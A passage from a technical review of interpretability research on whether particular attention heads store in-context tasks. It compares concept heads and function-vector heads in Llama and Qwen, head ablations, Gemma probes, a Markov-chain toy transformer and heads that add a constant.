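Hojel and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on what the averages contain, but they report only example pictures. They used the learned sets for low-light enhancement and in-painting on x-rays, which look very different from the photographs that supplied the averages. The model still did both tasks, with slightly blurry results. This makes it less likely that the averages work only by supplying the look of a typical photograph.

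In the second test they combined averages from different tasks:

$$\mu_{\text{combined}} = \mu_{\text{in-painting}} + \mu_{\text{segmentation}} - \mu_{\text{identity}}$$

The identity task copies the input, so subtracting its average should remove features that all grid prompts share, such as the layout. On a photograph with a missing square, the segmentation average alone produced a mask with holes, while the combined average produced a more complete one. The tasks seem partly separable, but the pictures don't show whether the averages represent rules or kinds of output.

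A stricter test would use averages from a task with similar outputs but a different rule, such as painting the lightest areas of a photograph white and the rest black. If the model still produced masks of the foreground object when these averages were inserted at the places in the segmentation set, the averages would mainly supply a black-and-white style, and the model would choose the foreground by default. If the model painted the lightest areas white, the averages would carry more of the rule.

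### Are heads (26,3) and (11,3) part of the learned sets?

Hojel and colleagues do not list the positions in any learned set, in either the paper or its appendix, so the link between the two heads with the best clusters and the task vectors that work is untested. The experiments show that the averages transfer the task as a set, but not that each member of the set is a task vector or that the set includes the heads that cluster.

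Finding (26,3) in a learned set would by itself be weak evidence that the head matters, because there is no penalty for including members that have no effect. At the starting probability of 27%, a random set includes at least one of the three groups in any given decoder head about 61% of the time, though the final probabilities may be quite different.

The released code should make better tests possible. A researcher could repeat the search from different random starting points and see whether it selects (26,3) more often than low-scoring heads in the same layer. If it does, the researcher could then remove (26,3) from a working set, leave the other averages in place, and measure how much performance falls. Inserting only the average of (26,3) would test whether it is sufficient.

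The most specific test would insert the colorization average at (26,3) and keep the segmentation averages everywhere else. A shift from masks towards colour photographs would show that the head's output helps determine which task the model does. The researcher would also need to make the same swap at heads in the layer whose outputs don't cluster, to check that the effect is larger at (26,3).

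## In language models, do the heads that group prompts by task drive the answer?

The image experiments did not show whether the heads with the best clusters help perform the task. Researchers have tested this directly in language models by scoring every head for how well its outputs group by task and for its causal effect on the answer, then checking whether the same heads score highest on both.

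### Two rankings of the same heads

Opiełka and colleagues began this work in 2025 with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. In each model, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to find the three heads whose outputs best grouped prompts by relation, regardless of language or question type. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector.

Opiełka and colleagues (2026) used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, categories ("apple" to "fruit") and effects ("rain" to "wet"). They wrote 1,050 prompts, with each relation appearing in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested the same two Llama models and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

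They ranked every head by its RSA score for relation and, separately, by its average indirect effect (AIE), which they averaged over all three formats.

The table shows how many heads are in the top $K$ of both rankings. The last column shows the average overlap if the two rankings of $N$ heads were unrelated, which is $K^2/N$.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
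|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The heads that group prompts best by relation are therefore not the heads with the largest causal effects. But Opiełka and colleagues overstate the separation when they call the two kinds of head disjoint. Two unrelated rankings of 1,024 heads would share none of their top five about 98% of the time, so the lack of overlap there doesn't suggest that the two properties exclude each other. In the top 100, the rankings share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance.

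Some of that excess may arise simply because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers. Two random selections from the same few layers overlap more than two from the whole model. Most heads also have an AIE close to zero, so the lower part of a top-100 list may include heads with hardly any effect.

### What each kind of vector groups by

For every prompt, Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top heads in each ranking to get one function vector and one concept vector. In Llama 3.1 70B, with five heads in each sum, the function vectors grouped by question type. Those from the same question type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, so changing the relation hardly changed them. The concept vectors grouped by relation across all three question types, but they still differed slightly by question type, with a mean similarity of 0.55 within a type.

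Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers chose the heads. They picked the concept heads for their high RSA scores, so the sum of those heads' outputs was likely to score highly on the same prompts. The result for function vectors doesn't have this problem, because the AIE doesn't measure grouping.

Function vectors with a similarity of 0.90 still carry information about the task. Within the multiple-choice prompts, they group by relation, although the groups are close together. The shared format makes up most of each vector, and the relation makes up a small, consistent part.

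In two cases in the 2025 study, grouping by task did not match performance on the task. The model gave the expected answer to 168 of 300 open-ended prompts, but the concept vectors could match the right relation even when the answer was wrong. Some of the other 132 answers may not be real errors, since a question can have several good answers. A model that gives "tiny" as the opposite of "big" has found the relation, even if the answer key has "small".

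In the other case, the model does a task even though no head groups prompts by that task. Llama 3.1 70B answered 98% of the "next" and "previous" questions about familiar lists such as weekdays. But no head scored above 0.16 for grouping these two tasks across different presentations, while the best head for verbal relations scored 0.75. The highest possible scores are similar, at roughly 0.87 and 0.82, so they don't explain the gap. The researchers point out that RSA with cosine similarity could miss a nonlinear representation. Still, a model evidently doesn't need a head that clusters by task to do the task well.

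The grouping also depends on the number of examples. The concept vectors in Llama 3.1 70B grouped by surface features when the prompt had one example and began to group by relation when it had two. The image study used one example per prompt, but its model is of a different kind and may need fewer examples to infer the task.

### Steering with function vectors and concept vectors

To find out whether the vectors influence answers, Opiełka and colleagues added them to the residual stream on prompts that suggest two tasks at once. Each prompt contains three examples of one relation and then two English-to-French translations. Their poster gives an example that runs "rich:poor, pretty:ugly, funny:boring, fast:rapide, strong:fort, start:". Left alone, the model tends to translate the last word. The researchers added the antonym vector $v$ at the last token,

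$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

and measured how much the probability of the antonym rose. They took the vectors from separate prompts, once in each format.

One such prompt had the query "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the two words or word fragments whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

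| Format of the prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts carried both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model produce an opening bracket, which is how the answers in those prompts begin. The concept vector favoured "sweet" in every case.

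The same pattern held more widely. Function vectors usually had larger effects when they came from English open-ended prompts, which match the format of the test. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but those effects were more consistent when the format changed. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts also raised the probability of French translations for many relations. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised it almost as much, which suggests that they carry a general signal for "answer in a foreign language".

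Another test reversed the languages. The prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, and the researchers added concept vectors from English antonym prompts. The model shifted towards the Spanish antonym, for example *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive). An English word list could not have caused this. The vector seems to strengthen the "opposite" relation, while the prompt determines the language of the answer.

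Concept vectors work poorly without examples in the prompt. In the 2025 study, adding function vectors to prompts with no examples gave 50% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B model, while concept vectors gave 14% and 2%. The comparison was uneven, because the function vectors combined 20 or 100 heads and the concept vectors only three. But concept vectors also had minimal effects without examples in the 2026 study, where the researchers searched for the best number of heads for each model.

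The steering strength also limits what the positive results show. The best value of $\alpha$ was 10 in three models and 15 in Qwen 2.5 72B, so the researchers added vectors many times longer than the sums the heads normally produce. Later layers can evidently respond to the direction of a concept vector, but these results don't show whether they respond to it at its normal length.

### Patching from one format into another

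Patching within a single format may bias the AIE ranking towards heads tied to that format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore took mean head outputs from prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another, using all six combinations of source and target format in Llama 3.1 70B. None of the top five concept heads ranked in the top five for causal effect in any combination. Between one and four of the usual function-vector heads did in each combination, always including head 18 in layer 31.

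Some of these transfers worked surprisingly well. A single head's mean output on multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer on English open-ended prompts by 0.23 on average. The largest gain from French to English open-ended prompts was 0.41. Patching into multiple-choice prompts produced gains of at most 0.02.

The gain of 0.23 is notable because the outputs of the main function-vector heads on multiple-choice and open-ended prompts are nearly orthogonal. The outputs might share a small component that produces the effect, or later layers might respond to several different directions in the same way. In either case, the effect can carry over between formats even when the output changes.

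### Detection and execution, or a backup circuit?

Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations for why concept heads, which group prompts by relation, have little causal effect. Concept heads might detect the relation, and function-vector heads might then apply it. They cite earlier research that found some internal features active whenever a text mentions capital cities, and others active just before a model names one. Alternatively, concept heads might be part of a parallel backup circuit that contributes little while the main circuit works.

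The heads' layers are only weak evidence about whether concept heads pass information to function-vector heads. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so none can use another's output, and at least some concept heads would have to be in earlier layers. The two kinds are distributed similarly across layers, which makes a strict sequence less likely, but an average over layers could hide many individual pairs in which the concept head comes first.

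The weak effect without examples is also hard to interpret. Adding a signal such as "antonym" to a bare prompt should make the model do the task if function-vector heads need only that signal, but they might also need to collect information from examples, which a bare prompt lacks.

Removing heads would better distinguish the explanations. If function-vector heads use the output of concept heads, removing the concept heads should change the outputs of function-vector heads in later layers and lower accuracy. If concept heads are only a backup, removing them from an intact model should have little effect, but removing them after the function-vector heads have been removed should lower accuracy further. Opiełka and colleagues did not remove heads in either study.

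### Removing the heads

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed both kinds of head in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They mainly asked whether heads whose outputs resemble human brain recordings matter for a task. They also ranked the heads by concept score and by causal effect, so the experiment also tests the earlier finding.

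The model had to complete a pattern, such as continuing "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" with "risk" to fit AAABAAAB. There were eight patterns, and each prompt included three solved examples of its pattern with different words. The prompts used English words, German words or symbols, and the questions were open-ended or multiple-choice. The concept score measured how well a head's outputs grouped 1,200 prompts by pattern despite these differences.

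The researchers then removed more and more heads from the top of a ranking by setting their outputs to zero. They compared the resulting accuracy with the average from five random removals of the same number of heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 125 heads with the largest causal effects, 2.4% of the total, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options.

Averaged over the 17 models, removing function-vector heads lowered performance more than removing random heads did, and the gap peaked at 42.6 percentage points when 12.5% of all heads had been removed. For concept heads, the gap peaked at 20.7 points, with 19.5% of heads removed. In every model, removing either kind lowered performance more than removing random heads, on average over the first 30% of heads removed.

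These results qualify the claim by Opiełka and colleagues, on their 2026 poster, that abstract representations "are not the ones driving" in-context performance. Concept heads matter less than function-vector heads, but they still contribute. A low AIE could not have ruled this out, because it tests whether one head is sufficient, not whether the model needs it. The damage also suggests that concept heads are not purely a backup, at least for this task.

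The size of the damage is harder to interpret because the randomly removed heads came from all layers, while concept heads sit mostly in the middle of the network. In Llama 3.1 70B, the 150 heads with the highest concept scores were all in layers 22 to 39 of 80. Removing a thousand heads from a narrow band of layers might do more harm than removing a thousand across all layers, whatever those heads represent. Random sets with as many heads in each layer as the concept-head set would control for this.

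The two rankings may also share many heads at this scale. In Llama 3.1 70B, 12.5% of the heads is 640 and 19.5% is about 1,000. If the overlap again exceeds chance, some of the harm from removing concept heads comes from heads that also rank high in the causal ranking. Removing only the concept heads with a low AIE would measure their separate contribution.

Another difficulty is that the researchers zeroed each head at every position in the prompt but calculated its concept score from only the last position. A head might group prompts by pattern at the last position and do something else earlier, such as recognising a repeated word, and zeroing it everywhere removes both functions.

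The causal ranking has a different limitation. Todd and colleagues averaged a head's outputs separately for each task, so each average could carry that task's rule. For the comparison across models, Pinier and colleagues averaged over prompts from all eight patterns, so the average can carry only what the patterns have in common, perhaps a general signal to complete a sequence. The 42.6 points therefore show that these heads are important for the task, but not that the model depends on them to identify the particular pattern.

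In a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 "repetition heads", which attend mainly to the repeated items in a sequence. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%. A classifier that read the outputs of 73 later concept heads, which group prompts by pattern, still identified the pattern on 100% of prompts, against about 13% by chance. So the concept heads can distinguish the patterns without the repetition heads, even when the model answers less accurately.

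### Readable at many positions, transferable at few

While all these experiments compare heads, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares positions in the prompt. The researchers tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals, counting the letters in a word and picking the middle word of a list.

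Every example in their prompts has a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:". The letters, the colons and the line break before "A" are the same in all tasks, so any difference between tasks at these tokens must come from the rest of the prompt. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the task from the residual stream at each token and layer. They also inserted the residual stream from each token into the same place in a prompt without examples, to test whether the model would do the task.

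After the first complete example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at every format token, while guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Transfer worked mainly at the colon just before the answer. At the other format tokens, it was close to zero for most tasks, with some success on three: naming the company that makes a product, picking the colour out of a list with animals, and picking the first word of a list.

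To control for vocabulary, the researchers also trained probes on nine list tasks that draw on the same words, such as picking the first word, reversing the list or moving its first word to the end. Accuracy stayed high. However, the tasks differ in length, with lists of three or five words and answers of one to five. The nine tasks have five different combinations of input and output length, so a probe that detected only length could get up to 5/9, or 56%, right. Higher accuracy requires other information, for instance to distinguish reversing five words from moving the first of five to the end.

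The paper calls the readable signal "inert", but this is too strong given two of its own results. Inserting the residual stream from the colon after "Q" at the final colon partly restored performance on some tasks, so the earlier position contains some usable task information. Transfer within the same position may have failed partly because that position is far from the answer. Later heads have to copy the information from there, and in a prompt without examples they may not attend to the right place.

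The two kinds of information also overlap. The researchers trained probes on the other format tokens in Gemma 3 27B and tested them on the colon before the answer. The probes identified every task correctly except for some list tasks, where accuracy was 75–81%. For the simpler tasks, 40–60% of the directions the probes used lay within the 20 main directions of variation in the transferable representations, compared with 10–25% for the other list tasks. A probe can therefore succeed at the colon before the answer by using a signal that is also present where transfer fails.

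Task vectors can also form separate clusters even when they induce the same task. In a t-SNE plot, vectors for plain antonyms, for three antonyms in a row, and for an antonym followed by a different task formed separate groups. Yet the vector from the mixed prompts, used alone, made the model do only the first part, the antonym. Its position in the plot may reflect vocabulary from the later parts or information about what comes next.

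These results concern the whole residual stream, so they don't show which heads carry the readable signal or whether different heads carry the transferable one. The closest evidence about heads comes from Qwen3, where function vectors built separately for each position also worked mainly at the colon before the answer.

Evidence for task-aligned representations can also be stronger in the residual stream than in single heads. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a small set of directions aligned with the relation in prompts about facts. In Llama 3 8B, patching 68–73 of the 4,096 dimensions from a clean run into a corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the remaining dimensions restored none. Patching the same number of random directions had little effect, and swapping in another relation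 moved the answers towards that relation.

This result is compatible with the split between concept heads and function-vector heads. Many components can write to the same 70 or so dimensions, and a head that groups prompts cleanly may contribute only a little of what is written there. Patching a subspace can also steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Their result does show that the relation can be concentrated in a few directions that affect the answer, even if the heads with the best clusters are not the main contributors to those directions.

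### What the evidence supports for each sense of storing a task

The task can be read from concept heads across formats, and from function-vector heads at least within a format. But if Gemma 3 is typical, being able to read the task from a head does little to set that head apart, because the task can also be read from the residual stream at positions that have little power to induce it. Within a single format, either kind of head could produce clusters in a plot. The image study used only one grid layout, so its clusters can't show whether head (26,3) is more like a concept head or a function-vector head.

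Concept heads come closest to being invariant. For verbal relations, their combined output stays similar across languages and question types, though it keeps some trace of the format. No head had similarly stable output for "next" and "previous". The output of function-vector heads differs between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, even where their effects carry over from one format to the other.

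The evidence that the model uses these heads is strongest for function-vector heads, whose removal did the most damage. The model also seems to use concept heads, but the evidence comes from a single pattern task, in a test that removed hundreds of heads at once and did not control for layer. There is no comparable test for the seven verbal relations.

Only function vectors clearly transfer the task to prompts without examples, and even they failed in Gemma 3. Concept vectors can strengthen a relation that the examples already suggest, but they rarely trigger the task on their own, so they don't meet the usual definition of a task vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* compared 12 tasks in six models and found that function vectors often steered a model successfully even when the logit lens, which converts activations directly into word predictions, could not decode the right answer at any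 intermediate layer. The logit lens tests for the answer rather than the task, so a probe for task identity might still have succeeded.

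## Has any single head been shown to carry the task?

The clearest case comes from a very small network. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to continue sequences of symbols and traced how it identifies the rule behind each sequence.

### One head in a two-layer transformer

The sequences come from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Every chain uses the same ten states but has its own table of transition probabilities. Chain A might usually go from state 3 to state 7, and chain B from state 3 to state 1. Gibson and colleagues drew $K$ tables at random before training, and each training sequence followed one of them. The task is the chain that generated the sequence, which the network can identify only from the states so far.

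Each layer has one attention block and one feed-forward network. Gibson and colleagues don't state how many heads a block contains, but their equations have only one query, one key and one value matrix per layer, which means one head. The output of the second attention block is therefore the output of a single head. Their term "task recognition head" refers to a whole circuit, including the feed-forward networks.

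When there are few chains, the trained network works like this:

1. The first head attends to the previous state, so each position holds information about a pair of neighbouring states.
2. The first feed-forward network turns each pair into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
3. The second head attends broadly across the sequence and averages these vectors.
4. The second feed-forward network combines the average with the current state and predicts the next one.

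In symbols,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

where $\varphi_n$ is the task vector, $s_n$ is the current state and $\hat\pi_n$ is the prediction.

The second step has to be nonlinear. Suppose one chain tends to produce ABABABAB and another AAAABBBB, so both sequences are half A and half B. If the vector for a pair were the sum of a vector for its first state and a vector for its second, the averages for the two sequences would be nearly the same. A vector specific to the pair AB lets the average reflect how often B follows A.

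Gibson and colleagues tested the task vector in three ways. First, they plotted it with t-SNE for a network trained on 64 chains. The vectors formed diffuse clouds early in training and separate clusters later, one for each chain. On its own, this plot would be the same kind of evidence as the plot for head (26,3) in the image model.

Second, they patched the vector. They ran the network on a sequence from chain B, saved the second head's output, and inserted it into a run on a sequence from chain A. The network then applied chain B's table to the current state of the A sequence. In the example above, if the A sequence had just reached state 3, the network would predict state 1 instead of state 7. The vector therefore carries a rule that the network can apply to a new input, not just a particular answer.

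Third, Gibson and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the vector and the chain. Identifying one of $K$ equally likely chains takes $\log_2 K$ bits, or 5 bits for 32 chains, and the estimate grew towards this maximum during training. This is weaker evidence than the patching because it relies on an idealised model of the vector. They took the pair vectors from the network and calculated how their averages would vary over sequences of 128 states, assuming a normal distribution. They left the 64-chain network out of the plot because its estimate fell late in training, probably as an artefact of the method.

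### Does the vector hold the task or a record of the input?

An average of pair vectors could simply be a compressed record of which pairs occurred, which is input content. Alternatively, it could represent the posterior over tasks, meaning the probability of each chain given the sequence so far. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover each of these from the vector. Since pair frequencies reveal a lot about the chain and vice versa, they compared each decoder with two references: one that read vectors optimised for the same quantity, and one that read vectors optimised for the other. They then rescaled the decoder's loss as

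$$\tilde L = \frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{same}}}{L_{\text{other}} - L_{\text{same}}}$$

A value of 0 means the network's vector is as good a source as one built for the purpose, and a value of 1 means it is no better than one built for the other purpose. The value was always above 1 for pair frequencies, but it was below 1 for the identity of the chain as long as there weren't too many chains for the size of the vector. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the vector represents the posterior. This is a much stronger finding than clustering, since vectors that recorded pair frequencies would also cluster by chain.

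A summary of input content can work as a task vector if later layers use it to infer the task. During training on few chains, the network goes through a stage in which the first head averages single states instead of pairs, so its output records only how often each state has occurred in the input. The later parts of the network use these frequencies to identify the chain, and patching in this average from another chain also makes the network predict by that chain's table.

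The network doesn't always form a task vector, either. With more than about 94 chains, it first develops an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies what came after them. If the current state is 3, the head's output shows what tends to follow 3 in this sequence, but not what tends to follow 7. The network can then predict sequences from chains that weren't in its training data, although no head holds the whole rule. With up to roughly 7,000 chains, by the researchers' estimate, further training eventually replaces this method with the task vector.

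### Three heads for adding a constant

The strongest case in a large language model comes from *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Each task is to add a constant $k$ between 1 and 30. Each prompt contains five examples, such as "5→12" and "41→48" for $k = 7$, and then a query. Llama-3-8B-instruct, which has 1,024 heads, gets 87% of the answers right.

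The inputs range from 1 to 100 for every $k$, so neither the example inputs nor the query reveals the task, which is the main advantage of a crossed design. But the average answer is about 51.5 when $k = 1$ and 80.5 when $k = 30$, so a head that responded only to the size of the answers would still vary with $k$. The inputs cover every last digit equally, so the answers do too, whatever $k$ is. A head can therefore get the last digit of $k$ only from how inputs and outputs are paired.

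To find the heads, Hu and colleagues averaged each head's output over 100 prompts for each $k$, giving a vector $h_k$. They then searched for weights $c_h$ between 0 and 1 such that the weighted sum $\sum_h c_h h_k$ makes the model add $k$ when inserted into a prompt without examples. The search minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{prediction loss}\big] + 0.05 \sum_h c_h$$

where the second term pushes the weights of unhelpful heads towards zero. Thirty-three heads ended up with weights above 0.2, and all the others were below 0.01. The plain sum of the 33 reached 85% accuracy, while the 33 heads with the highest average indirect effect reached only 31%. The search also worked for five values of $k$ that it had not used in training.

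Hu and colleagues suspected that many of the 33 heads only make the model answer with a number. So they replaced the outputs of some heads with an average over all values of $k$, which removes information about $k$ but keeps whatever the tasks have in common. When only layers 13 and 15 kept the information about $k$, the model still scored 83%. They then tested the heads in those layers one by one, keeping the other heads' outputs averaged.

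| Heads that supply information about $k$ | Strength | Accuracy without examples |
|---|---|---|
| (15,2), (15,1) and (13,6) | normal | 79% |
| (15,2) and (15,1) | normal | 61% |
| (15,2) | normal | 21% |
| (15,2) | 6 times normal | 85% |
| (15,1) | 5 times normal | 83% |
| (13,6) | 5 times normal | 66% |
| any other of the 33 heads in these layers | best found | at most 19% |

The result for head (15,2) at six times its normal strength is the best evidence that one head in this model contains enough information to specify the task. At normal strength, the head's output isn't enough to control the answer. Even when amplified, it depends on the other heads for the general signals that all the addition tasks share.

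Replacing the outputs of all three heads with their averages over ordinary five-example prompts lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three other significant heads usually barely changed accuracy. The model therefore depends on these three heads, but it still gets almost half the answers right without their information about $k$, so some of that information must reach the answer through other parts of the model.

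### A six-dimensional code for k

Hu and colleagues next looked for the part of each head's 128-dimensional output that carries the value of $k$. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to each head's 30 averages. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variation between values of $k$. Keeping only those six directions in each of the three heads lowered accuracy slightly, from 79% to 76%.

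Along several of these directions, a head's output rises and falls regularly as $k$ increases. The researchers combined these directions to fit six waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with period 10 has the same value at $k = 7$, 17 and 27, so it carries information about the last digit. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The waves with periods 25 and 50 change more slowly and distinguish small values of $k$ from large ones.

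This suggests that four dimensions encode the units digit of $k$ and two encode the tens digit. Hu and colleagues tested this by keeping or removing parts of the code. When they kept only the units part of head (15,2), the model usually got the last digit right even when the full answer was wrong, as in 68 instead of 58. When they removed the units part, errors in the last digit accounted for almost all the wrong answers. Contrary to their expectations, removing the period-2 direction alone had little effect, even on whether the answer was odd or even.

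A cluster plot would describe this code poorly. The outputs for $k = 7$ and $k = 17$ should be close in the units dimensions and further apart in the others, so the similarities between tasks also carry information. The head could also have a low cluster score if the remaining 122 dimensions varied a lot with the numbers in the prompt. The researchers analysed averages over many prompts, which hide this variation, so their results don't show how tightly the outputs cluster for each $k$.

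In a prompt whose examples used conflicting values of $k$, each of the three heads took most of its signal from the examples' answers, and the signal from each answer matched the difference between that answer and its input. Since the signal is already present at the answers, earlier parts of the model must have computed the differences, which the three heads then combine at the final position.

Hu and colleagues also believe that the model corrects itself, because when one example gives too strong a signal, the others tend to give weaker ones. For head (15,2), the correlations across the ten pairs of examples add up to about -1.7 on average, or -0.17 per pair. These correlations are weak, and correlation alone doesn't show that later examples respond to errors in earlier ones.

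### Recognising the labels and choosing between them

Addition tasks share one kind of answer, so a head that only identifies the kind of answer can't tell them apart. In text classification, some heads can identify the possible labels while others choose between them. Yang and colleagues call the label heads from their relabelling experiment "task recognition heads". They also looked for "task learning heads", which help the model match texts to labels. Their method, task subspace logit attribution, scores every head on each role.

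The task learning score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\left\|\mathrm{Proj}\, a\right\|}$$

where $a$ is the head's output, $w_{y^*}$ is the vector the model uses to score the correct label, $w_{y'}$ is the vector for an incorrect label, and the denominator is the recognition score, the length of the part of $a$ that lies in the subspace of the label words. In an invented example, suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" have length 1 and are at right angles. A head that raises the scores of both words by 5 has a recognition score of about 7.1 and a learning score of 0. A head that raises the correct word by 2 and lowers the other by 2 has a recognition score of only 2.8, but a learning score of 1.4, the highest possible in this case.

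Recognition heads attend to the labels in the examples, while task learning heads attend strongly to the query. Removing the top 3% of task learning heads lowers accuracy by about 30%, which is consistent with the model often guessing between the labels. The model still gives valid labels most of the time, but it mostly stops doing so when the recognition heads are removed.

Yang and colleagues steered the model by summing the outputs of the top heads and inserting the sum into prompts without examples. In classification, the recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level of ordinary in-context learning. The learning heads helped much less, and in their ICLR 2026 slides the researchers describe steering with these heads as having no effect. But when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels, the learning heads produced the largest improvement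 in ratings given by a language model.

The weak classification result may partly come from averaging outputs across prompts. A task learning head pushes towards "positive" for some queries and "negative" for others, so its outputs would tend to cancel out. For the same reason, its outputs might cluster by answer instead of by task.

### Does knowing the possible labels count as knowing the task?

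If the task is the rule that connects inputs to outputs, the labels aren't enough to identify it. Suppose one prompt labels good reviews "positive" and bad ones "negative", and another does the reverse. A head that responded only to the set of labels would give the same output for both prompts, even though their rules are opposite.

Steering with recognition heads works, but that doesn't show that the heads carry the rule. A prompt such as "I like this movie. Sentiment:" indicates what to judge even without examples. The model can judge sentiment from its training, so it may only need to know that it should answer with "positive" or "negative". A better test would be to take recognition vectors from prompts with reversed labels and check whether they make the model reverse its answers.

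Recognition heads seem to respond to more than the exact label words. Yang and colleagues found these heads using the labels "positive" and "negative", and removing them still harmed performance when they changed the labels to "favourable" and "unfavourable". Removing the heads had little effect with arbitrary labels, so they seem to track a family of related answers, which narrows down the task but doesn't specify the rule.

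### Comparing the cases

The table applies the four senses of storing a task to each case.

| | Second-layer head in the Markov network | Head (15,2) in Llama | Task recognition heads | Task learning heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the output carries | which chain produced the sequence | the value of $k$ | the likely set of labels | which label fits the query |
| Readable | yes, with decoders and in clusters | yes, from averages over prompts | the labels, not the full rule | the answer more than the task |
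| Invariant | across sequences from one chain | not tested across layouts | partly, when related words replace the labels | probably not, since the output depends on the query |
| Used | yes | yes, as one of three heads removed together | yes, as a group | yes, as a group |
| Transferable | yes, into a run on another chain | yes, if amplified and combined with averages from other heads | yes for classification, as a group | mainly for writing reviews, as a group |

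The Markov network is the only case in which one head, at its normal strength, has been enough to switch the task. But the network's design makes this much easier, because the second head is the only part of its layer that can move information between positions, whereas a layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 heads. Even in this small network, a version of the circuit restricted to the main connections no longer performed well once there were 64 or 128 chains, although patching the task vector still worked.

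The addition results also hold in other Llama models. In Llama-3.2-3B, one head at five times its normal strength reached 95% accuracy without examples, compared with 64% for an ordinary five-example prompt. The results hold only partly in Qwen-2.5-7B. Its best three heads reached 29%, compared with 91% for ordinary prompts, and only one of the three heads had the wave-like code. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama treats each number below 100 as one token.

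Numbers also have an order and digits that repeat in a cycle, which a head can encode as waves. Antonyms and translation have no such structure, so there is little reason to expect them to be encoded the same way or by the same three heads.

It is also unclear whether the code for $k$ would stay the same if the prompt format changed. Opiełka and colleagues found no head in Llama 3.1 70B that grouped prompts for the "next" task consistently across presentations, and adding 1 to a number is one version of that task. Hu and colleagues used only one layout, with arrows between numbers, so the two findings are compatible. One could test this directly by writing the same additions as number words or multiple-choice questions and checking whether the output of head (15,2) for $k = 7$ stays in the same place in its six dimensions.

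## How many heads does a task representation need?

Outside small networks and addition, researchers have usually had to combine the outputs of several heads to get a working task vector.

### From ten heads to a hundred

In 2023, Todd and colleagues built function vectors by adding up the outputs of 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 in Llama 2 70B, or about 2–3% of the heads in each model. They chose the number for GPT-J by testing different sizes. Accuracy levelled off at around ten heads on most of 18 tasks, though some tasks kept improving with more. They scaled the number up roughly in proportion to the total number of heads for the larger models, so their use of 100 heads in Llama 2 70B doesn't show that it needs that many.

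Each head had a small effect on its own. The largest average indirect effect was about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. In the largest model, inserting the mean output of the best head raised the probability of the right answer by less than four percentage points on average. Averaging over tasks is probably not the main reason the effects were small, because in GPT-J mostly the same heads ranked high on every task.

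### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads, which also appeared in the Markov network, copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Even this simple mechanism takes two heads, because an earlier head must first record, at each position, which token came before it. The earlier head is easy to miss. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* ranks the 144 heads of GPT-2 by how far their outputs differ from a prediction based on average attention. Three induction heads are in the top 20, while the heads that feed them are near the bottom.

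In a prompt made of questions and answers, the token just before each answer is the same as the last token of the prompt. An induction head at the last token should therefore attend to the example answers and output a blend of them. These outputs could cluster by task just because different tasks have different kinds of answers.

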